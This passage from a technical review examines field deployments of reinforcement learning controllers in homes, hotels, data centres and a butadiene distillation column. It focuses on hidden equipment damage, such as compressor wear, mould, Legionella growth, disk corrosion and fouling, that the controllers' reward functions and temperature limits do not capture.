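Recent field projects have tested RL in occupied buildings and protected the equipment in different ways. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in a 1920s house in Indiana with an air-to-air heat pump. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) reports on a policy run in a three-storey house in the Madrid area. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the chilled-water valves that regulate cooling in hotels.

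| Project | Duration | Result | Protection for equipment | Wear measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulayim and colleagues | A month for each method, with 23 usable days each | Energy savings of 20.9% with RL and 18.1% with MPC | The manufacturer's controls ran the compressor | No |
| Manjavacas and colleagues | 24 March to 5 April 2026 | Rooms mostly stayed within the comfort range; no comparison with another controller | At most two actions an hour | No |
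| Ali and colleagues | Since 19 September 2026, on 104 units | The policy has not yet moved a valve | A charge for valve movement, and fixed limits on its speed and frequency | No |

In the Indiana house, the policy set the thermostat once an hour, and the heat pump's own software decided when to start the compressor and how fast to run it. This keeps any protection the manufacturer built in, but it does not guarantee fewer starts, because changing the thermostat setting can still trigger them. Mulayim and colleagues recorded the heat pump's power, so they could probably estimate the number of starts from that data. They leave penalizing rapid changes in the control signal to future work.

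The savings are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.4% for RL. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The average indoor temperature was 18.3 °C under RL, 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C with the ordinary thermostat schedule. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for RL and 11.3% for MPC. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, which the paper says was the temperature they had asked for at that time.

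The two methods also ran almost two years apart, in early 2023 and early 2025, so any deterioration of the heat pump in between would make RL look worse in the energy comparison. Before this trial, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of peer-reviewed RL tests in homes, across four studies, and damage that takes years to develop would hardly show in that time.

Manjavacas and colleagues limited their controller to two actions an hour to protect the heat pump. In simulation, allowing up to 12 actions an hour did not substantially improve performance, because a heated floor takes much longer than five minutes to respond. A designer can easily run the same test for other slow systems.

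However, the limit applies only to the policy's commands, and the compressor can switch more often. The policy set the water temperature and opened or closed each heating circuit's valve. If several valves closed at once, the heat pump might reach its water temperature quickly, stop, and restart several times before the next command. Even a heat pump that switched only on command could start once an hour, or 24 times a day, and 20 starts a day would use up a rating of 150,000 starts in about 20 years. Manjavacas and colleagues report that the water temperature stayed close to 34 °C and suggest that this could extend the heat pump's life, which a count of compressor starts would test directly.

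The valves could wear too. Each received a command every half hour, so it could move up to 48 times a day, and the reward function included no penalty for movement. But most valves stayed open most of the time. The commands are an unreliable record of movement because the relays, housed in a metal cabinet, sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection and missed a command. To estimate valve wear, an engineer would need position feedback or a counter on the relay.

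Ali and colleagues built much more protection for valves into their hotel system. The policy's reward falls in proportion to how far a valve moves. Fixed software then limits each movement to 10% of the valve's range, ignores changes smaller than 2%, and holds the valve still for three five-minute cycles between movements. If this allows one movement every 15 minutes, a valve can travel at most 9.6 times its full range in a day. An engineer can compare this limit with the valve maker's rating before the policy takes over.

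So far the system has run only in shadow mode, in which software logs the policy's recommendations and nobody acts on them. On fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms, the recommendations swung between the extremes, probably because the policy never trained on this type of unit. The limiter would break such swings into smaller steps, so the valve could still move almost constantly. The shadow logs can't show how much the valve would move under the new policy, because the limiter calculates each recommendation from the valve's actual position, which the old controller set.

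The newer version of the system can learn from the building's own data every night, so its behaviour may drift after approval. Ali and colleagues limit each update by penalising departures from the approved policy, and they score the updated policy on data it has not trained on. The scores cover comfort, energy and how closely the policy follows the existing controller. Total valve movement would be easy to add.

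### Cool rooms and moisture

A policy that saves energy by lowering the room temperature can make a building damper without adding any water, because cooling the air raises its relative humidity. If the air in the Indiana house were at 50% relative humidity at 19.9 °C, cooling it to 18.3 °C would raise that to 55%.

Mould grows on surfaces, and the inside of an outer wall is colder than the room. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the surface temperature in a poorly insulated corner is 70% of the way from the outdoor temperature to the indoor one. With the air described above, the relative humidity at that surface would rise from 73% to 79%. Building designers commonly assume that mould becomes likely if it stays at 80% for a long period. If the room had started at 55% relative humidity instead of 50%, the humidity at the surface would rise from 80% to 86%, and the thermostat would still show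 an acceptable temperature.

This calculation only illustrates the physics. Mulayim and colleagues report neither humidity nor mould, and ventilation and the moisture occupants produce may matter more than a difference of 1.6 °C. The calculation still shows why an approver should ask for the humidity in the coldest rooms when a policy's savings come partly from lower temperatures.

The Madrid project measured humidity, but its simulator predicted it incorrectly because people took showers and left the bathroom doors open, which sent bursts of moisture into neighbouring rooms. Manjavacas and colleagues had to extend the building model to reproduce this. Humidity was among the inputs that most influenced the trained policy's actions, but the reward counted only temperature and power. The policy was therefore not rewarded for keeping the rooms dry, and may have been using humidity as a sign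 of something else, such as whether people were at home.

Moisture is one of the easier hidden harms to detect, because humidity sensors are cheap and this house already had one in each heated zone. A designer could add a humidity limit that tightens in cold weather, when wall surfaces are coldest. Someone would still have to check behind the furniture, since a sensor in the middle of a room does not measure conditions in a cold corner.

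### Hot water kept too cool

*Legionella* bacteria, which cause a serious form of pneumonia when people inhale contaminated droplets, grow best in water between about 25 and 45 °C and die within minutes at 60 °C. Heat pumps are more efficient when they heat a hot-water tank to a lower temperature, but REHVA, the European heating and ventilation federation, warns in *Legionella prevention in domestic hot water heat pump systems* that comfortable and efficient temperatures often overlap with those that favour bacterial growth.

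In an early field trial, Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018), in *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, used RL to decide when heat pumps should reheat the hot-water tanks in 32 Dutch houses. The policy cut the energy used for hot water by about 20%, or roughly 200 kWh a year per household, partly by postponing reheating until the occupants were likely to need hot water. For comfort, the water had to reach them at 45 °C or more.

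Meeting that requirement does little to show whether bacteria are growing in the tank. Each tank had a single temperature sensor, halfway up. Because hot water rises, the upper half can be warm enough for the occupants while the water near the bottom stays at 30 °C for days. Kazmi and colleagues point out that the sensor cannot show how the temperature varies within the tank, although they were concerned with predicting how much hot water is left. The policy's reward covered comfort, energy use and improving its model of the system, but not hygiene.

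Many hot-water systems periodically heat the tank to kill bacteria. Designers should keep this function outside the policy's control, because a reward for saving energy strongly favours skipping it. Heating a 200-litre tank from 45 to 60 °C takes about 3.5 kWh, so doing it weekly with an ordinary electric element uses about 180 kWh a year, nearly as much as RL saved. The net energy use is lower because the household uses much of the extra heat later, but a policy that could drop the weekly heating would probably learn to save energy by doing so.

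Another approach is to give the policy an estimate of bacterial growth. In *Reinforcement learning for occupant-centric operation of residential energy system*, Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg (2022) say they were the first to combine RL with a *Legionella* growth model, which they tested using hot-water records from three homes. Their related paper on hot-water systems, *An occupant-centric control framework for balancing comfort, energy use and hygiene* (2022), reports a 23.8% energy saving with comfort and hygiene maintained.

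This is more flexible than a fixed weekly schedule, because the policy can heat the tank when the risk is high and save energy when heavy use keeps the water fresh. The protection depends on the growth model and the temperatures it receives. If the model takes the mid-tank reading as the temperature of the whole tank, it will underestimate growth at the bottom, and the policy will delay heating too long. The policy also cannot account for bacteria in a rarely used pipe unless the model includes that pipe.

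A fixed minimum, such as reaching 60 °C at the bottom of the tank every week, would limit the damage from such errors. It would need a second sensor, low in the tank, and a timer that the policy cannot reset. The operator has to send water samples to a laboratory to find out whether the system is clean. These should include samples from the bottom of the tank and the least-used tap, where water is most likely to stand at a temperature that suits the bacteria.

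## Data centres: cooling energy, humidity and server failures

Data centres have a large published record of equipment failing under different cooling conditions, which batteries and buildings mostly lack. Microsoft counted disk failures at nine sites over several years, and the counts show that a temperature limit alone protects servers poorly. But this record does not come from data centres run by learned controllers. Google, Meta and researchers who ran a trial in China have published energy savings from such controllers, but not how many servers failed.

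### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings to its data-centre operators, and it reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls this figure the industry's best-known benchmark. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues, in a 2018 paper, criticised the claim as neither peer reviewed nor reproducible.

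*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. Over nine months, the improvement on past performance grew from 12% to around 30%.

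The system has eight safeguards. For example, the software discards actions whose results it cannot predict confidently and checks the rest against the operators' list of constraints. The local control system then checks them against its own list. If the system breaks a constraint, control passes to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Like interlocks, these safeguards cannot respond to damage that no sensor measures.

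Two changes in how the cooling equipment runs could affect wear. Operators had learned from the earlier recommendations to spread the cooling load across more machines. This reduces the load on each machine but increases total running hours, and a damage law is needed to tell which affects wear more. One operator praised the software for using winter weather to make colder water than usual, but colder pipes are more likely to collect condensation. Gamble and Gao report no maintenance data, so both effects are only possibilities.

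Google started with a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured. An approver should repeat the damage calculation for each wider range.

People disagree about whether this system counts as RL. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and their description would also fit MPC with a learned model, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls the system an RL algorithm. Luo and colleagues, whose chiller work grew out of Google's, call a similar design RL. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) goes further and includes a cooling controller that uses MPC, on the grounds that it learns a linear model of the plant through safe random exploration. Whatever the controller is called, an approver needs to know how far ahead it looks and what its objective includes.

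The system's present state is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as RL that still adapts to changing conditions, but repeats the 40% figure from 2016. No recent first-hand account appears to be public.

### Meta's airflow controller

Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outside air and evaporate water into it when it is too hot. According to a 2024 engineering post by Meta, the building management system keeps this air between 18 and 30 °C and between 13% and 80% relative humidity. Since 2021, an RL policy in one pilot region has chosen how much air the supply fans deliver, while separate control loops still handle temperature and humidity. The fans used 20% less energy on average, and water use fell by 4%.

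Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator. Training starts from a recorded state of the data centre and tries different airflow settings, and the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each setting. The policy is then trained to reproduce the best pairs of state and action. Simulation lets Meta train for weather that a site has not yet experienced, and for new buildings with no records. The simulator calculates energy use, temperatures and air pressure. Meta does not mention corrosion or component failures among the simulator's outputs, so the policy probably cannot learn about them.

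The policy's narrow scope limits the harm it can do. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a 20% cut in power requires only about 7% less air. If the air normally warms by 12 °C as it passes through a server, it would now warm by about 13 °C. This small rise also lowers the air's relative humidity. However, the 20% figure covers only the supply fans, and the servers' own fans may speed up to compensate.

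### Learning from a server room's records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy without a simulator and ran it in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 units that blow air across coils of cold water. Previously, a separate PID loop controlled each unit. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of several units together every five minutes.

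Offline RL learns from a fixed set of records and tries no actions of its own during training. One room supplied about 180,000 records from 20 months and the other about 140,000 from 15 months. Each record contains a state s, the action a that the old controller took, and the next state s′. The researchers calculated the reward r afterwards from a formula. A neural network then learned Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by moving its estimates towards

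r(s, a) + γ × Q( s′, π(s′) )

where π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in the next state. The old controller may never have taken that action in such a state, in which case no record can correct a wrong estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy will favour the action, and further training will carry the error back to earlier states.

Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the policy to maximise

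λ × Q( s, π(s) ) − ( π(s) − a )² − symmetry error

Here λ sets the weight of the estimated reward, and the squared term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The symmetry error comes from a separate model of how heat moves through the room. This model includes a map of which sensors and cooling units are close together, and it predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time. The two predictions should mirror each other. If they do not for some action, the model is probably unreliable there, and the policy learns to avoid that action.

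The reward penalises fan power, valve opening and high temperatures, including those in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air. Each cold-aisle sensor reading T adds a penalty proportional to

ln( 1 + exp(T − 25) )

with T in °C. This equals 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C and 0.69 at the 25 °C limit. The policy therefore has a reason to stay below the limit, but the formula does not forbid crossing it. Humidity readings are among the policy's inputs, but humidity does not appear in the reward. Neither does the movement of fans and valves, although the software averages each command with the previous four to smooth out changes. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is about eight hours.

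In 2,000 hours of tests during 2024, the policy cut the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limits. Other learning methods did less well on a testbed with 22 servers, where two of the methods let the cold aisle exceed a stricter limit of 22 °C.

Two thousand hours of testing, less than three months, was long enough to check temperature control but not slow damage. In the longest direct comparison, each controller ran for 14 days, one after the other, and the policy controlled only four of the ten units in the room. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which could shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed steady after the policy took over, but they did not report chiller energy.

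### What the savings figures measure

Uptime Intelligence warns that savings from AI cooling "are not always directly comparable" and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The figures from these three controllers measure different things.

| Controller | Energy measured | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling energy per unit of cooling delivered | Performance before AI control | About 30% |
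| Meta | Supply fans | Original airflow control | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Air-cooling units, relative to server energy | PID loops | 14–21% |

The cooling units in the Chinese rooms used 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the saving is about 1% of the servers' energy. This figure is more useful for weighing the saving against extra failures.

Research papers are even harder to compare. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, cite a review in which savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%. They also classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a working data centre. These counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. None of the 28 counted the emissions from manufacturing equipment, so they would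 have recorded the electricity a controller saved but not the emissions from replacing servers it wore out faster.

### What made a million disks fail

Manousakis and colleagues followed 1.07 million disks at the nine Microsoft sites for 1.5 to 4 years. Disks caused 89% of hardware failures on average. In the table, "hot" means at least a tenth of the temperature readings inside were above 24 °C, and "humid" means at least a tenth of the humidity readings were above 60%.

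| Site | Air inside | Cooling | Disks failing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD1 | Cool, dry | Chillers | 1.5% |
| CD2 | Cool, dry | Cooling towers, with chillers when needed | 2.1% |
| CD3 | Cool, dry | Outside air | 1.8% |
| HD1 | Hot, dry | Chillers | 2.0% |
| HD2 | Hot, dry | Cooling towers, with chillers when needed | 2.3% |
| HH1 | Hot, humid | Outside air | 3.1% |
| HH2 | Hot, humid | Outside air | 5.1% |
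| HH3 | Hot, humid | Outside air | 5.1% |
| HH4 | Hot, humid | Outside air | 5.4% |

The four humid sites were all hot and all used outside air, so the table alone cannot prove that humidity caused the failures. The sites also had different servers and disks. But CD3 used outside air and had few failures, and HD1 had fewer failures than HH1 despite being hotter on average.

The types of failure point more directly to humidity. A disk's mechanical parts sit in a sealed case, while its controller board and connector are exposed to the air. For the most common disk model at each site, controller and connection faults made up 33% of failures at HD1 and 66% at HH1. If those shares held for all disks, these faults would have affected about 0.7% of disks a year at HD1 and 2.0% at HH1. Other faults would have been slightly less common at HH1 (1.1% against 1.3%), so the exposed electronics would account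 for the whole difference in failure rates between the sites.

The timing also fits slow corrosion. Disk failures at HH1 did not rise during the disks' first summer. In the second summer, the daily failure rate was four to five times as high for three months, and technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. Most were the same model and about a year old. A trial as long as Zhan and colleagues' could have run entirely within the first summer without revealing a problem.

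Average humidity would not have revealed the problem either. HD1 held steady at around 50%, while HH1 averaged only 43% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Corrosion speeds up so steeply with humidity that the damp periods add more of it than the dry periods prevent. If the spread was roughly normal, the humidity coefficient fitted to HH1's disks implies that its air would corrode electronics about as fast as air held constantly at 56%.

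Humidity mattered more than temperature even when the data centres stayed within 10–35 °C and 20–80% relative humidity, the range then allowed by ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling.

### The disk-life model

Manousakis and colleagues treat a disk as having two separate ways to fail. In simplified form, the failure rate is

F = F₁ × AF + F₂ × AF × exp[ b × (RH − RH₀) ]

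F₁ is the rate of mechanical failures under reference conditions, and F₂ is the rate of controller and connection failures. AF is the Arrhenius acceleration factor for temperature. The humidity term applies only to the exposed electronics. At HH1, temperature accounted for about 8% of the predicted failure rate. Earlier models that used temperature alone predicted no increase over the 1.5% baseline.

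The model also gave a good estimate for CD3, where servers had their disks behind the processors. Air entered those servers at 19.9 °C and 44% relative humidity, but it reached the disks at about 42 °C and 13%. The model predicted that 1.75% of disks would fail each year, and 1.8% did. HH1 had its disks at the front of the servers, and 3.1% failed each year. The model predicts that 2.7% would have failed if they had been at the back. An engineer who applies the model therefore needs the temperature and humidity at the disk, which can differ greatly from those at the air inlet.

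One weakness of the formula for judging a controller is that, with fixed F₁ and F₂, it ignores past conditions. It therefore predicts the same number of failures in two equally humid summers, but at HH1 most of the failures came in the second. Manousakis and colleagues explain the delay by saying that each humid period uses up part of a disk's life. An engineer can model this by adding up corrosion over time and predicting failure when the total reaches a threshold.

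In the model, a temperature limit can also make corrosion worse. Suppose the outside air is at 35 °C and 30% relative humidity. Evaporating water into it can cool it to 30 °C at about 47% humidity, or to 26 °C at about 67%. Both are within the permitted range. With the coefficients from the disk study, the exposed electronics corrode nearly three times as fast in the cooler air. A policy rewarded for low temperature and low energy use would probably evaporate more water, because evaporative cooling uses little energy. Manousakis and colleagues suggest that operators consider running somewhat hotter in summer, but caution that their results apply only to the conditions at their sites.

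### When extra failures are worth accepting

A cooling method can be a good choice even if it leads to more failures. Manousakis and colleagues compared the cost of cooling by chillers, cooling towers and outside air, including the cost of replacing the extra disks. They used HH4, the site with the highest failure rate, to represent outside air, and its cooling still cost about 74% less than chillers and 45% less than cooling towers over 20 years. Large data centres already keep several copies of their data, so software can cope with a higher disk failure rate.

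A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. The study assumes that a site with chillers uses 1.7 kWh in total for each kWh its computers use, and a site cooled by outside air uses 1.12 kWh. At the study's price of $0.07 per kWh, outside air saves about $356 a year for each kilowatt of servers. If each kilowatt of servers contains ten disks, raising the failure rate from 1.5% to 5.4% costs an extra 0.39 disks a year, or $39 at $100 per disk. The saving is about nine times the cost, not counting the savings from a cheaper building.

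The same reasoning is much less favourable to a controller that saves a little more energy in an existing building. Zhan and colleagues' best result in their second room saved about 1.2% of the servers' energy, worth about $7 a year per kilowatt of servers at the same prices. A rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the annual disk failure rate would cancel that saving. The disk failure rates at Microsoft's CD1 and HH1 differ by more than twice that amount.

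Nothing suggests that the Chinese policy caused such a rise. The rooms it controls appear to recirculate their air, which is usually cleaner than outside air, and humidity does less harm in cleaner air. But the calculation shows that an operator cannot assume Microsoft's conclusion holds for every controller that saves energy. A failure can also cost far more now, because an AI accelerator board can cost hundreds of times as much as a disk. Even a few extra failures could therefore outweigh a small energy saving. Accepting them is reasonable if the operator counts them and the total cost still falls.

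### Controlling humidity in the tropics

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe an RL controller with an explicit humidity limit, designed in Singapore, where the outside air is hot and damp all year. They tested limits of 80%, which matches a common server rating, and 65%. They chose 65% because many airborne pollutants start to absorb water at about that humidity and form corrosive pastes and acids. According to research they cite, humidity has little effect on servers in clean, recirculated air. Staying within a server's humidity rating may therefore not protect it enough in a building that draws in polluted air.

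Every minute, the policy sets the airflow, the share of hot exhaust air mixed with the outside air, and how much a coil cools the incoming air. Mixing in exhaust air warms the supply air, which lowers its relative humidity. On a typical day at 27 °C and 71% humidity, warming the air by about 1.5 °C lowers the humidity to 65%. On a rainy day at 26 °C and 95% humidity, the air would have to reach nearly 33 °C to get down to 65%. That is above the study's strictest temperature limit of 32 °C, so the coil has to run, which uses more energy.

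Le and colleagues compared two ways to enforce the limits. One policy had a fixed penalty for each degree and each percentage point over the limit. For the other, training adjusted the weight of each penalty:

new weight = old weight + step size × (recent average humidity − limit)

with a similar formula for temperature, and no weight allowed below zero. With the 65% limit, the adjustable penalties kept humidity violations lower during training but led to greater use of cooling power. With the 80% limit, both policies nearly eliminated violations by the end of training. Le and colleagues report that, overall, the version with adjustable penalties saved more energy and broke the limits less than the alternatives.

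The adjustment formula uses the average humidity over the last 50 minutes, so the penalty weight can fall even if the humidity exceeded the limit for part of that time. This matters for corrosion because short damp periods could then become more frequent. An engineer could correct this by basing the adjustment on the total time and amount above the limit, or on the corrosion rate.

The evidence comes from a simulation that used records from a real testbed, and the final test covered about three and a half days of weather. The simulator's humidity predictions had a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Leaving a margin of that size below 65% would mean setting the limit at about 58%, which would use more energy. Nobody measured corrosion under the policy. In the disk-life model, however, exposed electronics corrode about 2.7 times as fast at 80% humidity as at 65%, which suggests that the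 study was right to control humidity.

### What changes with liquid cooling

Many servers for AI now use liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. Humidity matters less to the parts the liquid cools, though air may still cool other parts. Slow damage can now occur inside the coolant loop. The table lists some likely forms of this damage, based on general engineering knowledge rather than measurements from plants under RL control.

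| Damage | How a policy could speed it up | Routine measurements | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion of plates and fittings | Hotter coolant or faster flow | Temperature, flow, sometimes conductivity | Coolant sample, checked for dissolved metals and remaining corrosion inhibitor |
| Deposits in the plates' narrow channels | Long periods of slow flow | Pressure drop, chip temperature at a known load | Checking filters or opening a plate |
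| Bacterial growth | Warm, slow-moving coolant | Usually none | Coolant sample |
| Cracks in solder joints | Larger or more frequent temperature swings | Chip temperature | X-ray or microscope |

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have counted failures in liquid-cooled servers on the scale of Microsoft's disk study. Recent work has focused on control and emergencies. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a benchmark for RL controllers of liquid cooling. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that coordinates computing, power and cooling, including the response to leaks. A quick response can save nearby servers, but a leak detector reacts only after coolant has escaped. Corrosion may have been thinning the metal for months by then.

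Temperature swings could become a bigger concern because AI training can make many chips change power at once. A cooling policy that saves pump energy by slowing the coolant flow while chips are busy makes the swings larger, because the chips get hotter at peak load. Slowing the flow only while they are idle shrinks the swings, because the chips cool down less between peaks.

If a policy increased the typical temperature swing from 30 °C to 36 °C, each cycle would do about 1.4 times as much damage to some metals and 2.5 times as much to the plastic around a chip, based on the Coffin–Manson exponents given earlier. An operator can count these cycles from existing logs of chip temperature. Those logs don't show corrosion, so the operator would also need a coolant sample from before the policy takes over to know whether dissolved metal is rising faster afterwards.

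## Chemical plants: distillation, corrosion and fouling

An RL policy has controlled part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column's owner, ENEOS Materials, makes synthetic rubber and uses the column to purify butadiene, one of the raw materials. The companies involved have reported on steam use, product quality and operators' workload, but not on the condition of the equipment. The process industry has standard methods for working out which operating conditions damage which equipment, so the plant's engineers could probably work out whether the policy is affecting the equipment's condition.

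### The column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The two main substances in this column boil at similar temperatures, so the liquid level and heat supply both need close control. The heat comes from steam and waste heat. Using more waste heat saves steam, but rain, snow and sudden temperature changes upset the balance, according to Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the plant's control system and the policy.

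Neither PID loops nor advanced process control (the industry's term for MPC and similar methods) had automated this task. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose the column because it still relied on manual adjustment, and left alone the loops where conventional control already worked well.

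Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. "Factorial" means that the policy treats each valve separately instead of learning a value for every combination of settings. With ten settings per valve, ten valves have 10 billion combinations but only 100 individual settings. "Kernel" refers to judging a new situation by its similarity to situations met in training. "Dynamic policy programming" penalises large changes to the policy from one training update to the next, which makes learning steadier but does not limit how far or how often a valve moves.

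The chiller policy of Luo and colleagues passed setpoints to existing controllers, but this policy sets the valve positions directly.

Yokogawa and ENEOS first trained the policy on a simulator. Yokogawa's 2022 account says the plant model came from design information, while Control Global says the team built it from plant data. Both may be true, but the source affects how the model represents damage. A model built from design information describes clean heat exchangers and new valves, while one fitted to plant data includes the effects of any deposits present when the data were recorded. Neither would simulate the growth of deposits unless someone added a model of fouling.

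Engineers then checked the policy against past records, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and against live data for stability and product quality. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they retrained it. For the next six months the policy ran in advisory mode, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system.

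Closed-loop operation began on 17 January 2022. Rules limited the policy's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off. Limiting the policy from outside was sensible, since *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as still a major challenge for RL in process control.

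The policy ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that some operators phoned during that time to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the policy had been in routine use for more than four years.

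According to a footnote, the 40% figure is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column uses. The baseline was a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, so the figure does not show how much steam RL would save compared with a good automatic controller.

The accounts also seem to disagree about which version of the policy produced the results. Yokogawa's success story says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Its 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. These may be different events, but an approver would want to know which version produced each result.

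All of this information comes from the companies themselves. Control Global's article reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

### What the accounts leave out

None of these accounts mentions fouling in the column, the condition of the heat exchangers, corrosion or valve wear, so we cannot tell from them whether the policy harmed the equipment. Sakura said that the policy had run without "model-related problems", but that does not describe the condition of the equipment. The operators' remark that the column "remains in a satisfactory state" appears in an answer about keeping the level steady, so it probably does not refer to an inspection.

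Valve wear is the easiest item to estimate. An operator who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 adjustments a year. The companies do not say how often the policy acts, but at one adjustment a minute it would make over 500,000 a year. Many small movements may wear a valve less than a few large ones, so an engineer would need the total distance travelled and the number of reversals to estimate the wear. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to reduce that to about 2%. Tighter control may well need more valve movement, as it did in the pumped-storage simulation.

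If the policy supplies more of the heat from waste heat, the steam-heated surfaces in the heat exchangers may run cooler and collect deposits more slowly. The exchanger that recovers the waste heat would transfer more heat and may foul faster. Faster fouling there would reduce the heat it delivers, so the policy would have to use more steam and the 40% saving would shrink. A year-by-year record of steam use, corrected for production and weather, would help check for this, but the published accounts give only the 40% figure.

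The column has also had regular maintenance shutdowns, when technicians would normally open and inspect equipment. ENEOS could compare the deposits, wall thicknesses and valve parts found before 2022 with those found since. That comparison would be better evidence about hidden damage than further years of good product quality.

### Popcorn polymer

Butadiene plants can also suffer hidden damage from popcorn polymer, a hard, porous solid that forms when butadiene reacts with itself. According to *TPC Factual Update 10 29 2020* (2020) from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reactions with oxygen can start this process. Without an inhibitor, the polymer then grows exponentially and can burst the equipment around it.

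This happened at the TPC Group's plant in Port Neches, Texas, in November 2019, though no RL controller was involved. CSB (2022) found that the plant had taken a pump out of service for several months, which left a "dead leg", a length of pipe with no flow through it. It also found that polymer grew inside for 114 days without anyone at the plant recognising it, until the pipe burst and released butadiene, which exploded. The blast injured three people, the fires burned for more than a month, and the authorities evacuated everyone within four miles.

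Exponential growth leaves little time to act. If the polymer doubled every ten days (an illustrative rate), it would grow about 2,700-fold in 114 days. A month before the end, it would fill only an eighth of its final volume, and an inspector who found it then might reasonably think it could wait for the next shutdown. The accident investigators asked the US chemical industry's trade association for guidance on how much polymer in a unit is dangerous, as CSB's *Status Change Summary ACC (TPC R5) C AAA* records. Without such a figure, an engineer cannot set a damage budget for a controller.

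A policy could create a dead leg without breaking any limit on temperature, pressure or level. If it were rewarded for saving energy and could choose between two pumps, it would always use the one that was even slightly more efficient, leaving the other idle and the pipe beside it stagnant. The Yokkaichi policy moves only two valves, so it probably cannot do this. A designer who lets a policy control pumps in butadiene service should add a fixed rule that flushes or runs the idle pump. A 2016 safety review at Port Neches recommended flushing such pipes every month, but the plant never acted on it.

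Polymer can also disable the safety devices that back up the controller. About two months before the explosion, a TPC employee noted that the emergency relief valve on a heat exchanger was "plugged solid with popcorn and polymer", according to Port Arthur News' *Ongoing probe into 2019 explosions reveal “loss of containment;” TPC Group responds*. Anyone who approves a policy and relies on relief valves and interlocks to protect against its mistakes should therefore ask when those devices were last tested.

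### How operating choices cause damage

Other process plants face five common types of hidden damage. The table pairs each with a change an optimiser might make to save money or raise output. The examples come from general engineering knowledge, not from plants under RL control.

| Damage | Change that can pay | How the change can cause damage | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | Cooling the top of a column to recover more product | Water condenses and dissolves acids from the vapour | Ultrasonic wall-thickness readings |
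| Fouling (deposits on surfaces) | Slower pumping | Weaker flow removes less of the deposit | Opening the exchanger |
| Coking (carbon deposits) | A hotter furnace outlet, for higher yield | Hydrocarbons break down on the tube wall | Infrared survey of the tubes |
| Catalyst deactivation | Less hydrogen, which is expensive | Carbon covers the active surface faster | Activity tests on a sample |
| Creep (slow stretching of hot metal) | Higher firing rate | Metal under stress deforms faster when hotter | Tube diameter, metal samples |

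The first row shows why an upper temperature limit can miss corrosion. Many metals corrode faster when hot, but acid corrosion at the top of a column begins when the temperature falls low enough for water to condense. Boilers have a similar problem at their cold end. Taking more heat out of the exhaust gas saves fuel, but if the gas cools too far, sulphuric acid condenses on the metal and corrodes it.

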